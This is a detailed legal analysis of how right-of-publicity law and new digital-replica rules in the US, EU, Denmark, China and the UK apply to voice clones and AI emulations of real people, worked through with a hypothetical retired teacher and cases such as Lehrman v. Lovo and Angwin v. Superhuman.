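Congress has not passed a general right of publicity, so the rules vary by state. California has both a common-law right, which its Supreme Court recognised in 1979 in a dispute over Bela Lugosi's estate, and a 1971 statute, section 3344 of the Civil Code. New York has only a statute, sections 50 and 51 of its Civil Rights Law. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), Judge Oetken lists the elements of a New York claim. The journalist Julia Angwin's lawyers set out the elements of a California claim in her complaint against Grammarly's owner, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026).

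| | California common law | California section 3344 | New York sections 50 and 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the defendant used | The person's identity | Name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness | Name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice, within the state |
| Purpose | The defendant's advantage | On or in products, or to advertise or sell | Advertising or trade |
| Missing permission | Consent | Prior consent | Written consent |
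| Further requirement | Injury | Knowing use | A suit within one year |

If Joan had retired to the United States, her spoken consent could be enough in California, but in New York she would have to give it in writing. She wouldn't need to be famous to be protected in either state. The legal scholar Jennifer Rothman points out that many states let anyone sue, and that claims can reach beyond advertisements to comic books and video games. California's statute also sets minimum damages of $750, which helps people whose names have no market value.

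None of this would stop the former pupil who argues with a private emulation of Joan, since he isn't advertising or selling anything. New York courts also exempt uses that are newsworthy or of public interest.

### From a photograph to a whole identity

The phrase "right of publicity" comes from a dispute over chewing gum, Haelan Laboratories v. Topps (1953). Haelan had paid baseball players for the exclusive right to use their photographs to sell its gum. Topps knew about the contracts and got some of the same players to sign with it too. Topps argued that a player's only right in his photograph was not to have his feelings hurt by its publication, so his contract with Haelan was just a promise not to sue Haelan. Judge Jerome Frank, writing for the federal appeals court in New York, disagreed. He reasoned that ballplayers didn't mind appearing in advertisements as long as they were paid.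 A player therefore had a right in the commercial value of his photograph, separate from privacy, and could license it exclusively.

Under Frank's reasoning, a company could buy the rights to a person's likeness and enforce them against others. New York's courts later refused to recognise the common-law right he had described, so the state protects likenesses only by statute.

The Supreme Court has decided one right-of-publicity case, Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard (1977). Hugo Zacchini performed as a human cannonball at an Ohio county fair. He asked a reporter not to film him, but the reporter did, and a television station showed the whole fifteen-second act on the news. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the First Amendment did not protect the station from liability. It reasoned that people who could watch the entire act at home had less reason to pay for it, and that performers, like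 inventors and authors, need some prospect of payment. The station could have reported freely on Zacchini without showing his entire act. An emulation can compete with its subject in a similar way, but it gives new performances, and the Court ruled on the broadcast of one that Zacchini had already given.

Midler v. Ford (1988) extended protection to an imitated voice. Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial. When her agent refused, the agency hired Ula Hedwig, one of her former backing singers, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The agency had a licence for the song and used neither Midler's name nor her picture. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 3344 did not help Midler, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's and "likeness" meant a visual image.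 But it held that she had a common-law claim, because a voice identifies a person much as a face does and the agency had deliberately sought what was valuable about hers. The court limited its holding to the deliberate imitation of a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product.

The same court applied the rule in Waits v. Frito-Lay (1992). Frito-Lay's agency based a Doritos jingle on Tom Waits's song "Step Right Up", a parody of advertising patter, and hired a musician who had perfected an imitation of him. A jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation for the use of his voice and $2 million in punitive damages. The Ninth Circuit upheld both awards and accepted that the law protected his voice but not his musical style. The largest part of the compensation, $200,000, was for injury to his feelings. Waits had said publicly that musicians shouldn't do commercials,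 so listeners who took the voice for his would have thought him a hypocrite. Much of the harm came from this false impression of his values, but he could recover for it only because the agency had imitated his voice.

White v. Samsung (1992) gave the broadest protection. Samsung's humorous advertisement, set in the future, showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*. Vanna White, who turned the letters on the show, sued. The Ninth Circuit agreed with Samsung that the robot was not her "likeness" under section 3344, but held that the common-law right protects identity, however an advertiser evokes it. The court reasoned that if the law protected only a fixed list of features, a clever advertiser could avoid them all and still profit from White's fame. It added that the most famous people are the easiest to evoke indirectly.

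Judge Alex Kozinski dissented in 1993, when the full court declined to rehear the case. He thought the panel had turned a right against the use of White's likeness into a right to stop anyone from reminding the public of her. Many people could have worn the wig and gown, and viewers thought of White because of the game board, so in his view she was claiming her role on the programme more than her own identity. He also objected that the panel had created a broad right without the limits, such as fair use and an expiry date, that protect later artists under copyright.

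His objection is more serious for emulations than it was for the robot. Samsung wanted viewers to think of a particular woman, and the court could find that it did without deciding how much of her personality she owned. If evoking someone's personality were always enough for a claim, Joan might have one against a novelist whose fictional schoolteacher ends every lesson with a joke. The Ninth Circuit was also only interpreting California law, and the state's Supreme Court has final authority over what that law means.

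### Transformative use

The California Supreme Court limited the right of publicity in Comedy III v. Saderup (2001). The artist Gary Saderup sold lithographs and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, and the company that owned the rights to the dead comedians' likenesses sued him. Adapting an idea from copyright's fair-use doctrine, the court held that the First Amendment protects a work that adds significant creative elements to turn a likeness into something new, but not one whose value is essentially the likeness itself. In close cases, judges can also consider whether the work sells mainly because of the celebrity's fame. Saderup lost because his drawing, though skillful, was essentially an accurate likeness. The court suggested that Andy Warhol's portraits might be protected because they comment on celebrity.

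Two cases about the same series of video games show how the defence works for an interactive copy. Electronic Arts sold college football games whose players had no names. In Hart v. Electronic Arts (2013), Ryan Hart, a former Rutgers University quarterback, complained that the game's Rutgers quarterback had his shirt number, height, weight, home state and wristband. Samuel Keller, who had played for Arizona State and Nebraska, made a similar complaint in a case that another appeals court decided in July 2013. The company replied that the games contained much original work and that users could alter the players.

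Both courts ruled two to one against the company. They focused on the copied athletes rather than the games as a whole, and found that the digital quarterbacks did what the real ones were known for, in the same sort of stadium. Hart's court added that an option to change his appearance was not enough to make the likeness transformative, since realism was a large part of the games' appeal. The dissenting judges thought the majorities gave too little weight to everything else in the games.

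These rulings are a problem for anyone who sells emulations. The digital Hart threw passes that the real one never threw, and that did not help Electronic Arts, so a builder may not succeed by arguing that an emulation is creative because every reply is new. The more convincingly a company advertises that its chatbot answers just as Joan would, the more the chatbot resembles Saderup's drawing. Accidental mistakes in the imitation aren't much of a creative contribution either, though an openly satirical Joan would have a better chance in court.

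### Lehrman v. Lovo

The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage accuse Lovo, which sold computer-generated voices, of cloning their voices. In July 2025, Judge Oetken ruled on the company's motion to dismiss their suit. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the law would provide a remedy. The following account is therefore the actors', and no court has found that it happened.

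Lovo approached both actors through Fiverr, a freelancing website, without giving its name. In 2019, an account that they say belonged to a co-founder told Sage that her recordings were test scripts for radio advertisements and would stay inside the company. She received $400. In 2020, a Lovo employee told Lehrman that his were for internal, academic research. Lehrman asked for a guarantee that nobody would use the scripts for anything else, and then asked whether anyone would rearrange them. The employee reassured him on both points, and Lovo paid him $1,200.

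In July 2023, the two actors heard what sounded like Lehrman narrating a podcast. They learned that Lovo was selling his voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and hers as "Sally Coleman". They estimate that customers may have used his voice in hundreds of thousands of projects. Lovo told their lawyers that it had permission, that sales were negligible and that it had withdrawn both voices. The actors dispute that it withdrew them.

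The actors' copyright claims mostly failed. They owned copyright in their recordings, but federal law allows anyone to make a new recording that imitates the sounds of an old one, and Lovo's software produced new sentences instead of replaying the scripts. Oetken also held that a voice in itself is too abstract for copyright to cover. He let Sage continue with a claim that Lovo had played part of her actual recording to investors. He dismissed the claim about training the software because the actors had not explained what training involved, but he let them try again.

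Trademark law didn't protect the actors whose voices were cloned either. Oetken accepted that a voice can sometimes work like a brand, but customers hired these actors for the sound itself, so the voice was closer to a product than to a brand. He worried that a broader rule would let Lehrman sue a newcomer who happened to sound like him.

The New York publicity claim survived because the statute names "voice" and, as state courts had already held, protects a person's identity. Lovo argued that because New York had passed a separate law about digital replicas of dead people, replicas of the living must be lawful. Oetken rejected this. New York's highest court had held in 2018 that a computer-generated image could count as a portrait of a living person, so the legislature didn't need a new law to protect the living. He thought cloning might be worse than older kinds of copying, since someone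 with a short sample can make the voice say anything, indefinitely. He also ruled that the invented names did not defeat the claim. New York courts have often rejected suits over fictional characters who share a few traits with a real person, but here the actors alleged that Lovo had copied their whole voices.

The one-year time limit was a serious obstacle. In New York, the year normally starts when the defendant first publishes the material, even if the victim hasn't seen it, and Lovo had published the voices well over a year before the actors sued in May 2024. But a genuine republication restarts the year. Oetken reasoned that a clone differs from an old photograph on a website because it keeps producing new recordings, and he let the claim go ahead without settling whether it was in time. If other courts agree, a builder can't treat an emulation as safe after a year, because its next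 answer may restart the limit.

Oetken let two further claims proceed. He held that the Fiverr messages could form a binding contract, even though Lovo's people had used screen names. He also allowed a consumer-protection claim over Lovo's promise to give subscribers full commercial rights. Subscribers who used the voices could themselves be liable in New York, so anyone who licenses a clone has a reason to ask where it came from.

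The actors filed a revised complaint three weeks later, and Lovo again asked the judge to dismiss it. On 27 May 2026, before the hearing, Lovo filed for liquidation. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) states that the filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company and any attempt to take control of its property. Oetken paused the case the next day, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Berkeley-based AI company Lovo files for bankruptcy* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. The liabilities figure can't include much for losing a class action. Even if the actors win, they may collect little. If Lovo still has the voice clones, the halt could also make it harder for the actors to get them deleted.

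### Angwin v. Superhuman

Angwin's case is about names. In August 2025, Grammarly gave subscribers who paid $12 a month a tool called Expert Review. According to her complaint, a user who submitted a draft saw a message that the software was finding experts, followed by "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin". The tool then described her career and put her name beside short comments such as "Sharpen the opening". Clicking on a comment opened a longer suggestion, which Grammarly described as inspired by her, and a button for inserting an example. Other users were shown Stephen King or Neil deGrasse Tyson as experts. Angwin learned about the tool from an article by the journalist Casey Newton, who had found that he was on the list of experts too.

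She filed the suit on 11 March 2026, for herself and hundreds of others. Paragraph 22 of the complaint comes closest to describing an emulation. In it, she alleges that Grammarly analysed her published work, drew conclusions about what she would advise, and presented them as her advice, although in many cases she "may not agree with that advice." She had seen some of this advice, and in LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over "Expert Review" AI Feature* (2026) she complains that the edits made sentences worse and more complex.

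Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, initially defended the tool by saying that it referred to these experts only for educational purposes and because their published work was publicly available, according to thehuman2ai's *Grammarly faces class action over AI expert review feature* (2026). Public availability is a reasonable answer to a complaint about reading her articles, but it doesn't explain why her name was on the advice. The company has since withdrawn Expert Review and admitted that it "fell short", according to The A.V. Club's *Grammarly ditches "Expert Review" after expert rebellion and class action suit*, though this apology for the product is not an admission of liability.

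No court has decided whether Grammarly broke the law or whether users thought Angwin had taken part. Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), which tracks the case before Judge John Koeltl, listed no ruling as of June. Authors Alliance's *Will the Grammarly Lawsuit Show Us Yet Another Area Where Existing Law* (2026) argues that existing law is probably enough to deal with the dispute without the NO FAKES Act.

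That seems right for the use of her name. But a publicity claim does not require bad advice, so Angwin would have much the same case if every comment had been excellent. She could also win without the court deciding whether Grammarly may predict her opinions. Her proposed class consists of people whose names appeared in the tool, and a company could avoid similar suits by deleting the names and keeping the predictions.

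### A voice clone under an invented name

Suppose a company clones Joan's voice from her oral-history interview and sells it for audiobooks as "Ruth Ellery". Joan would have a good claim in New York under Oetken's reasoning, because the company used her voice in trade without her written consent. The invented name wouldn't help the company.

Joan would still have to show that some people could recognise her, but probably not that the public could. In 1984, New York's highest court allowed a suit over an advertisement that showed a woman and her daughter from behind as they bathed. The woman's husband had recognised them. Joan's daughter and former pupils could give similar evidence.

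Joan would have a harder case in California. Midler's common-law claim depended on a widely known voice, which Joan doesn't have. Section 3344 protects anyone's voice, but the court in Midler refused to apply it to an imitation. Joan's claim under that section would therefore depend on whether a clone counts as her own voice or as an imitation. She could argue that no other person supplied the sound, whereas in Midler's case Hedwig sang. The company could reply that the software had made a new recording.

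David Greene, a former host of the American radio programme *Morning Edition*, has brought a case that may help to settle this. In *Greene v. Google* (2026), he accuses the company of using his voice without permission for NotebookLM, which turns documents into podcasts with two AI hosts. Google gave the male host no name, but Greene alleges that it resembles him in "sound, tone, cadence, and mannerisms", as quoted by the federal judge Charles Breyer in *Greene v Google LLC et al* (2026). Breyer sent the case back to state court in July. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Google suffers another legal setback as Judge Breyer grants David Greene's* (2026) explains that he saw the claims as concerning the voice the product generates, not the recordings used to train it, so copyright law did not displace them. In October, a California judge rejected Google's argument that the complaint was legally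 insufficient, according to Coats (2026) in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*.

Neither ruling establishes that Google copied Greene's voice. If the evidence shows that the voice came from someone else, Greene, like Midler, would have to prove deliberate imitation. If the two people merely sound alike, he should lose, for the reason Oetken gave about newcomers.

### A chatbot under the subject's name

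Joan Pritchard has a much simpler case against a company that charges $12 a month for "Ask Joan Pritchard". The company uses her name to sell the product in both states, and she doesn't have to prove that anyone recognised her style or was fooled. A notice saying that the answers come from software may reduce confusion, but it doesn't replace her consent.

The company's best argument is that publishers sell biographies under their subjects' names without permission. Courts protect those books because they are about the person, and the company could fairly claim the same protection for a chatbot that discussed Joan's history of the mills in the third person and with sources. A chatbot that answers as Joan is closer to the football games, whose digital quarterbacks did what the real players were known for. If Joan was known for explaining history, a chatbot that explains history in her name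 does the same. A court would probably side with Joan against the subscription service. The outcome for a free classroom version is harder to predict, since it might not count as trade and has a stronger claim to free expression.

An injunction against the service might achieve less than Joan hoped. If the court ordered the company only to stop using her name, the company could still sell the same model, which would predict what she would say just as before, under another name.

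### An unnamed model of the subject's values

Suppose the company trains a model on Joan's interview and writing until it can predict which of two essays she would mark higher and which historical sources she would trust. A textbook publisher pays to use it as "an experienced teacher's judgement". Neither the publisher nor its readers know that the teacher was Joan.

Joan would probably lose under both statutes, because the company hasn't used her name, voice, picture or other likeness. Copyright doesn't protect her standards for a good essay either. Her best argument would rest on White, which protected identity without a fixed list of features. But Samsung's robot worked only because it made viewers think of Vanna White, and here nobody thinks of Joan. Her claim would be stronger if the publisher hinted at who she was, or if her former pupils recognised her from the comments on their children's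 essays.

Courts have been wary of treating every profitable use of personal information as a use of identity. A judge in the Southern District of New York held in *In re Hearst Communications State Right of Publicity Statute Cases* (2022) that Hearst had not infringed its subscribers' publicity rights by selling lists of them, but took no position on whether the practice was a cause for concern. Joan's model differs from such a list because it makes new judgements in her place, while a list records facts about people. But Hearst's lists identified their subjects, and the textbook publisher's product does not.

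Joan could reasonably reply by citing Haelan and Zacchini, where the courts cared that someone was taking commercial value without paying for it. The publisher is getting something it might otherwise have hired her to provide, and hiding her name only makes it harder for her to find out. But it is hard to set a limit on this argument. A young teacher who spent ten years in the next classroom may also have learned to mark essays as Joan would, and nobody thinks he owes her a fee. A court would have to explain why a company that does this with software is different, perhaps because it copied one identifiable person's record systematically and can sell the result to thousands of customers at once.

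A contract could protect Joan without that argument. If she had allowed the interview only for a local archive, she might be able to enforce that restriction even if no one recognised her in the product, much as Lehrman and Sage are trying to do with their Fiverr messages. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so it would not bind a company that had worked from her published book.

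Other current suits may not settle the matter. In 2026, the singer Jason Isbell and several other musicians sued Suno, whose software generates songs. They allege that Suno extracts and exploits musicians' identifying attributes, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. A ruling for them could extend protection beyond names and exact voices, but attributes that identify a musician are presumably ones that listeners can recognise. Book narrators and others have sued Google and Meta over the use of their voices to develop AI. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that both companies have asked judges to dismiss the claims. Those cases could test whether training a system on a person is itself a use of that person's identity, though they concern people's voices rather than their values.

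A ruling could settle Joan's case only in the unusual event that the company admitted building the model from one person's record to reproduce that person's judgement, and both sides agreed that no customer could tell whose judgement it was. The court would then have to decide whether "use of identity" requires that someone recognise the subject or only that the model be derived from the subject, and whether copyright law displaces the claim. Greene avoided the copyright question because his claims were about a voice that people could hear, but a claim based only on how the company made the model looks much more like a complaint about training on Joan's writing.

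The California Supreme Court would be the best court to decide this, since White interpreted that state's common law. New York's courts have less freedom to extend protection because they must work from the statute's list. If the California court held that derivation is enough, builders would need permission even for anonymous models of a single person. If it required recognition, builders could avoid the right of publicity by leaving out the name, voice and face, and people in Joan's position would have to depend on contracts or new legislation.

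## What the new laws on digital replicas cover

Convincing fake songs and videos of famous people prompted much of the recent legislation, so the new laws mainly protect voices and faces, and a few also protect names. Most of them would not help Joan Pritchard against a model of her judgement that doesn't use her name.

The most ambitious measure is the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on voices and likenesses that free-speech groups oppose. Senators Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn introduced the current version in May 2026, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amended text on 18 June. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, reports that the vote was unanimous but that the equivalent House committee had not taken up its own version. On 30 September, Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which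 any one senator can block. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), Ted Cruz blocked it over free-speech concerns, although he had voted for the bill in committee. As of early December it had not become law, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

### What counts as a replica

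The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that is readily identifiable as someone's voice or visual likeness. It must appear in a sound recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission in which the person did not perform, or in which they did perform but someone has materially altered the fundamental character of their performance. The definition excludes authorised remixing and remastering.

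A spoken emulation of Joan would easily meet this definition, because every answer is a new recording in which she did not perform. A typed answer would not meet it, however well it predicted her opinion, because a text chat may be a "transmission" but would still have to transmit her voice or likeness. The bill doesn't define "voice", so a lawyer could argue that the word covers a writer's voice in prose, but that argument is weak because the rest of the definition is about recordings and pictures. The sponsors also describe a narrower aim. In *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), a statement from her office, Senator Marsha Blackburn talks about scammers and predators who exploit a person's "voice and visual likeness without permission".

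### Who can consent, and for how long

While Joan is alive, only she can authorise a replica, which is close to the strict view of consent. She can license the right but can't sell it, and her creditors can't take it if she goes bankrupt. A licence must be in writing, include a "reasonably specific description of the intended uses", and last no longer than ten years. For a child, the limit is five years, a court must approve the licence, and it ends when the child turns 18. Licences under a union agreement that deals with digital replicas are exempt from these rules.

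The version of the bill introduced in May would have let a representative sign for a living adult. The amended text requires the person's own signature, which protects actors from careless agents. This requirement may also rule out replicas of people with advanced dementia who never signed anything, because the bill has no rule about guardians for adults.

These conditions are less demanding than the ones Danaher and Nyholm proposed. Joan would know what the replica was for, but the builder wouldn't have to let her try it first, and she couldn't withdraw her consent early unless she had negotiated that right. "Answering pupils' questions about the Chartists" is presumably a specific enough description of use to be valid, but "conversation with family members" might not be.

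When a licence ends, the company may keep using replicas that already exist in recordings or videos, provided it follows the old terms. Without this rule, a studio would have to withdraw a film after ten years. For an emulation, the rule seems to let the company keep past conversations but not generate new ones. But the drafters evidently had films and songs in mind, so a court might have to decide how the rule applies to emulations.

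### The right after death

After Joan's death, the bill follows the family view instead. The right passes under her will or to her heirs, who can license or sell it to anyone. It lasts ten years. The heirs can then renew it five years at a time, up to seventy years after her death, if they register with the Copyright Office and show authorised public use of her voice or likeness during the previous two years.

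The amended text counts the sale of an old film or recording as public use, so a film star's estate could renew the right with almost no effort. Joan's daughter would probably lose the right after ten years if she had kept her mother's voice private. This is odd for a law about consent, because the heirs who most want to prevent a replica are the least likely to have licensed one.

The bill would also apply to people who are already dead. If a person died at least ten years before enactment, the heirs would have to register no later than 90 days after the law took effect and show recent public use. Martin Luther King Jr. died in 1968, so his estate could hold the right until 2038 at the latest.

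### Who would be liable

Anyone who knowingly makes an unauthorised replica available to the public would be liable. So would anyone who knowingly offers the public a product designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual", or who markets one for that purpose. Companies that offer general tools for cloning voices or making videos would not be liable just because a customer misused them. A website that hosts users' uploads would become liable only after receiving a valid notice or court order, or deliberately avoiding receiving one.

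The rule about products is more useful against emulations, because the builder is selling a product that generates new statements. But a company that sold a clone of Joan's voice as "Ruth Ellery" could argue that its product didn't identify anybody. Joan would then have to rely on the recordings and show that people could readily recognise her in them.

The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), which Coons and Blackburn drafted, also excludes games that players customise from the rules on user uploads. The final text protects anyone whose replica resembles a real person by chance, but only if the real person is not publicly known or has a voice or likeness with no commercial value. Even if Google's podcast host sounded like David Greene by coincidence, Google probably couldn't use this protection, because Greene is well known and made his living with his voice. Google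 would have to argue instead that it didn't know it was offering a replica of him.

An individual would owe at least $5,000 for each work that contains an unauthorised replica, and a company that isn't a platform would owe at least $25,000. If the victim's losses and the violator's profits add up to more, the victim could claim those instead. For an illegal product, the company would owe at least $25,000 per product, however many statements the product has generated. A company running a successful emulation service would therefore worry more about losing its profits or facing an injunction than about the minimum. Joan would have three years to sue from when she discovered the violation or should have discovered it, which is much better for her than New York's one year from publication.

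### Takedown and new statements

Instead of suing, Joan could send the platform a notice, which must identify the material and state her good-faith belief that it was unauthorised and that no exclusion applied. The platform would have to remove the material as soon as feasible. Services that mainly host users' uploads would also have to block later copies that match its digital fingerprint, a code calculated from the file. Someone who sent a notice without considering in good faith whether the material was unauthorised and whether an exclusion applied could owe $25,000 or more.

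If the uploader contests the removal and the platform chooses to restore the material, it has to wait at least 14 days, which gives Joan time to sue.

This system works much better for finished videos than for emulations. Suppose someone runs a public, talking emulation of Joan and users post clips of its answers. Each clip is a new file with a new fingerprint, so blocking one doesn't block the next, and Joan would have to keep sending notices. A notice against the emulation itself would work better, and the bill allows one if the service was mainly designed to replicate her or marketed that way. This could still fail if the builder ran the emulation on its own website and no platform could remove it.

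### Exclusions and state law

The bill excludes replicas in genuine news reports, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. It also excludes documentary, historical and biographical portrayals, even partly fictional ones, unless they give the false impression that the person took part. These exclusions don't cover sexually explicit replicas. The bill exempts educational institutions only if they are accredited, nonprofit and not seeking commercial advantage.

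A museum's talking emulation of a dead sculptor would have a good claim to the biographical exclusion. A company that sold schools a talking emulation of Henry Ford might have one too, but it couldn't use the exemption for educational institutions. Under the bill, disclosing the use of AI is no defence for an unauthorised replica, but a clear label would still help the builder by making it harder to claim that visitors mistook a biographical portrayal for an authentic recording.

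The bill would override state claims about replicas of voices and likenesses in expressive works, except claims under statutes and court-made law that existed on 2 January 2025. States would therefore have less freedom to add new protections. They could still pass laws about text-only emulations, which fall outside the bill's definition of a replica.

### Tennessee and California

Tennessee's ELVIS Act has been in force since 1 July 2024, and Donaldson notes that the federal bill would leave it in place. The Act gives every individual a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. It defines a voice as a sound that is readily identifiable and attributable to a particular person, whether actual or simulated. This definition includes imitations, which would settle the question the older California cases left open. It covers only sounds, so it excludes a person's writing style.

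Under Tennessee's law, someone can be liable for using a person's name without consent to advertise or sell a product, knowingly publishing an unauthorised voice or likeness, or distributing software whose main purpose is to produce one. The law has exceptions for news, commentary, satire and similar uses to the extent that the First Amendment protects them. The right to control these uses lasts for ten years after death, and then for as long as the heirs keep using it commercially.

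Because the Act covers names, it would probably apply to a company that sold a text-only "Ask Joan Pritchard" chatbot in Tennessee. It would not protect the predictions themselves, or apply to a free chatbot that nobody used to sell anything.

California's AB 2602, in force since 1 January 2025, applies when a contract for an individual's personal or professional services lets the other party use a digital replica in place of work the individual would otherwise have done in person. Such a clause is unenforceable for new performances if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the individual had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union whose agreement covers them. An actor who had either could still be bound by a vague clause. Even for an actor who had neither, the clause is enforceable for uses consistent with the contract and with the fundamental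 character of the original recording.

AB 2602 would have helped a performer asked to sign away a voice for "all purposes". It doesn't protect against people who have no contract with the subject. Its definition of a replica is almost the same as the federal bill's, so it doesn't protect writers either. A newspaper could ask a columnist to sign a clause that lets it train a model on her work and publish new columns in her style after she leaves. The model would replace her labour much as a voice clone replaces an actor's, but AB 2602 would not make the clause unenforceable.

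### Denmark's draft

Denmark proposed adding a right to one's own likeness to its copyright law. Under the draft, nobody could publish a realistic, digitally generated imitation of a person's physical characteristics, such as their face or voice, without their consent. According to EPRS (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, protection would last for fifty years after death. This is simpler than the American scheme of renewals, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone has used the dead person's image commercially.

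People would mainly enforce the right by reporting imitations to online platforms, which must deal with illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The draft would exempt caricature, satire, parody, pastiche and social criticism. According to IP Helpdesk (2026), an EU advice service, the exemption would not cover misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. An earlier draft, translated in AEPO-ARTIS's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025), extends the protection to foreign nationals, so Joan could rely on it in Denmark.

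The measure's planned start date moved from 31 March to 1 July 2026. On 1 June, the IP Helpdesk still described it as a draft expected to take effect a month later, so it is safer to treat it as a proposal than as settled law. The measure focuses on physical characteristics, so it does not cover text-only emulations.

### The EU's disclosure duty

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires disclosure instead of the subject's consent. Under Article 50, companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as image, audio or video content that resembles something real and would falsely appear authentic. If a work is clearly artistic, satirical or fictional, the disclosure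 can be made in a way that doesn't spoil it.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving providers of existing systems more time to meet a related duty to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect.

A text-only emulation isn't a deepfake under this definition, but the duty to tell users they are talking to AI does not depend on voice or appearance. A commercial chatbot that answers as Joan would therefore have to make clear that it is a machine, but could then go on answering as Joan. In this respect the EU rule is almost the reverse of the NO FAKES Act, which requires permission and does not treat a label as a defence.

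Europeans may have more protection under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Dennemeyer's *A new sense of self* suggests that it can apply to a replica clear enough to identify someone. The GDPR covers information about identifiable people in any form, including their opinions, so a builder who trained a model on Joan's interview and letters would need a legal basis even if the model never produced any output. Consent is one possible basis, but a company could instead claim that its legitimate interests outweigh hers. The GDPR also exempts purely personal use and doesn't cover the dead.

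### China's two sets of rules

China already protects faces and voices from imitation. Its Civil Code, in force since 2021, forbids making or publishing someone's portrait without consent, with some exceptions, and applies similar rules to the voice. In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court applied the voice rules to a voice clone. A voice actor had recorded audiobooks for a company, which gave the recordings to another firm to build a text-to-speech product. The court held that owning the recordings did not include a right to clone her voice, and awarded her 250,000 yuan. Her case is very similar to what Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage allege against Lovo.

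The newer rules regulate services. In April 2026, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on digital humans. They would require a prominent label and forbid anyone from using another person's personal information to create a digital human without that person's consent. The draft concerns virtual figures, so a chatbot with no face probably falls outside it.

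China's rules on humanlike AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, come closer to describing an emulation than the Western laws do. The draft of December 2025 covered services that simulate human personality traits, ways of thinking and styles of communication, and that interact emotionally with users through text, images, audio or video. A text-only griefbot fits this description. But the rules mainly protect the user, for example by requiring reminders that the other party is an AI and by limiting emotional dependence. The draft would also have banned services that simulate the relatives of elderly users, so an elderly widower couldn't have used an emulation that his wife had prepared for him with her consent. An essay-marking model based on Joan's judgement wouldn't be covered, because it offers no emotional interaction.

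### The British actors' letter

People in the United Kingdom have no general right over their own likeness. In November 2026, about 5,000 members of the performers' union Equity, including Ian McKellen and Olivia Colman, signed an open letter to the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, according to The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses*. They asked for new legislation to give performers, politicians and members of the public rights over "our personality, encapsulating voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness".

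The word "mannerisms" could extend protection further than the American laws do. If Joan always ended a lesson on a joke, a chatbot that did the same might be copying a mannerism, even in text. Her opinions are not on the list. The letter is also aimed at "malicious" replicas, which might not include a polite, well-sourced chatbot. The scope of protection would depend largely on how a future bill defined "mannerisms" and "malicious".

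### Whether text-only emulations should be covered

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | What it mainly requires | Covers text alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES Act | Bill | Permission for public replicas of voice or visual likeness | No |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force | Permission to use name, photograph, voice or likeness | Only where the name helps to sell something |
| California's AB 2602 | In force | Specific terms, or proper representation, in some replica contracts | No |
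| Danish draft | Adoption unconfirmed | Permission for realistic imitations of physical characteristics | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Duties set to apply from August 2026 | Disclosure that AI is involved | Yes, but requires no permission |
| China's rules on humanlike services | In force | Protection of users from deception and dependence | Yes, for emotional interaction |
| China's rules on digital humans | Draft published in April 2026 | Labels, and consent to use personal information | Probably not |
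| Equity's proposal | Request for a law | Rights over voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness | Unclear |

The best argument for covering text is that the harm often comes from what the emulation says. If an emulation tells Joan's family that she would have wanted them to sell the house, the advice may mislead them as badly in writing as in speech. The Arizona judges' objection to the Christopher Pelkey video would apply just as well to a written statement. The current definitions also let a builder avoid the replica rules by switching off speech, even though the model and its answers stay the same.

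Writers have a further reason to want protection. The new laws cover sound and pictures, in which an actor's work is recognisable, but they leave out text. Columnists and historians work mostly in text, so the laws don't cover the kind of emulation most likely to compete with them.

However, it is much harder to tell whose opinions are in a text than whose voice is in a recording. A court can compare a voice clone with recordings of Joan. But thousands of people agree with her that the mill owners were worse than they admitted, so that opinion in a model's answer could come from her record or from the model's general training. If the law protected predicted opinions themselves, it could also catch a biographer who wrote that Joan would have opposed the closure of the library, or a newspaper that estimated how a senator would vote. Legislators could exempt these uses, but the exemptions would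 have to be so broad that the rule would cover little.

Enforcement would also be worse if the bill covered text. A fingerprint can't match a paraphrase, so platforms would have to judge whether a passage sounded like something a particular person believed. *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026) calls the existing bill a new layer of internet censorship, and that criticism would be far more convincing if text were included.

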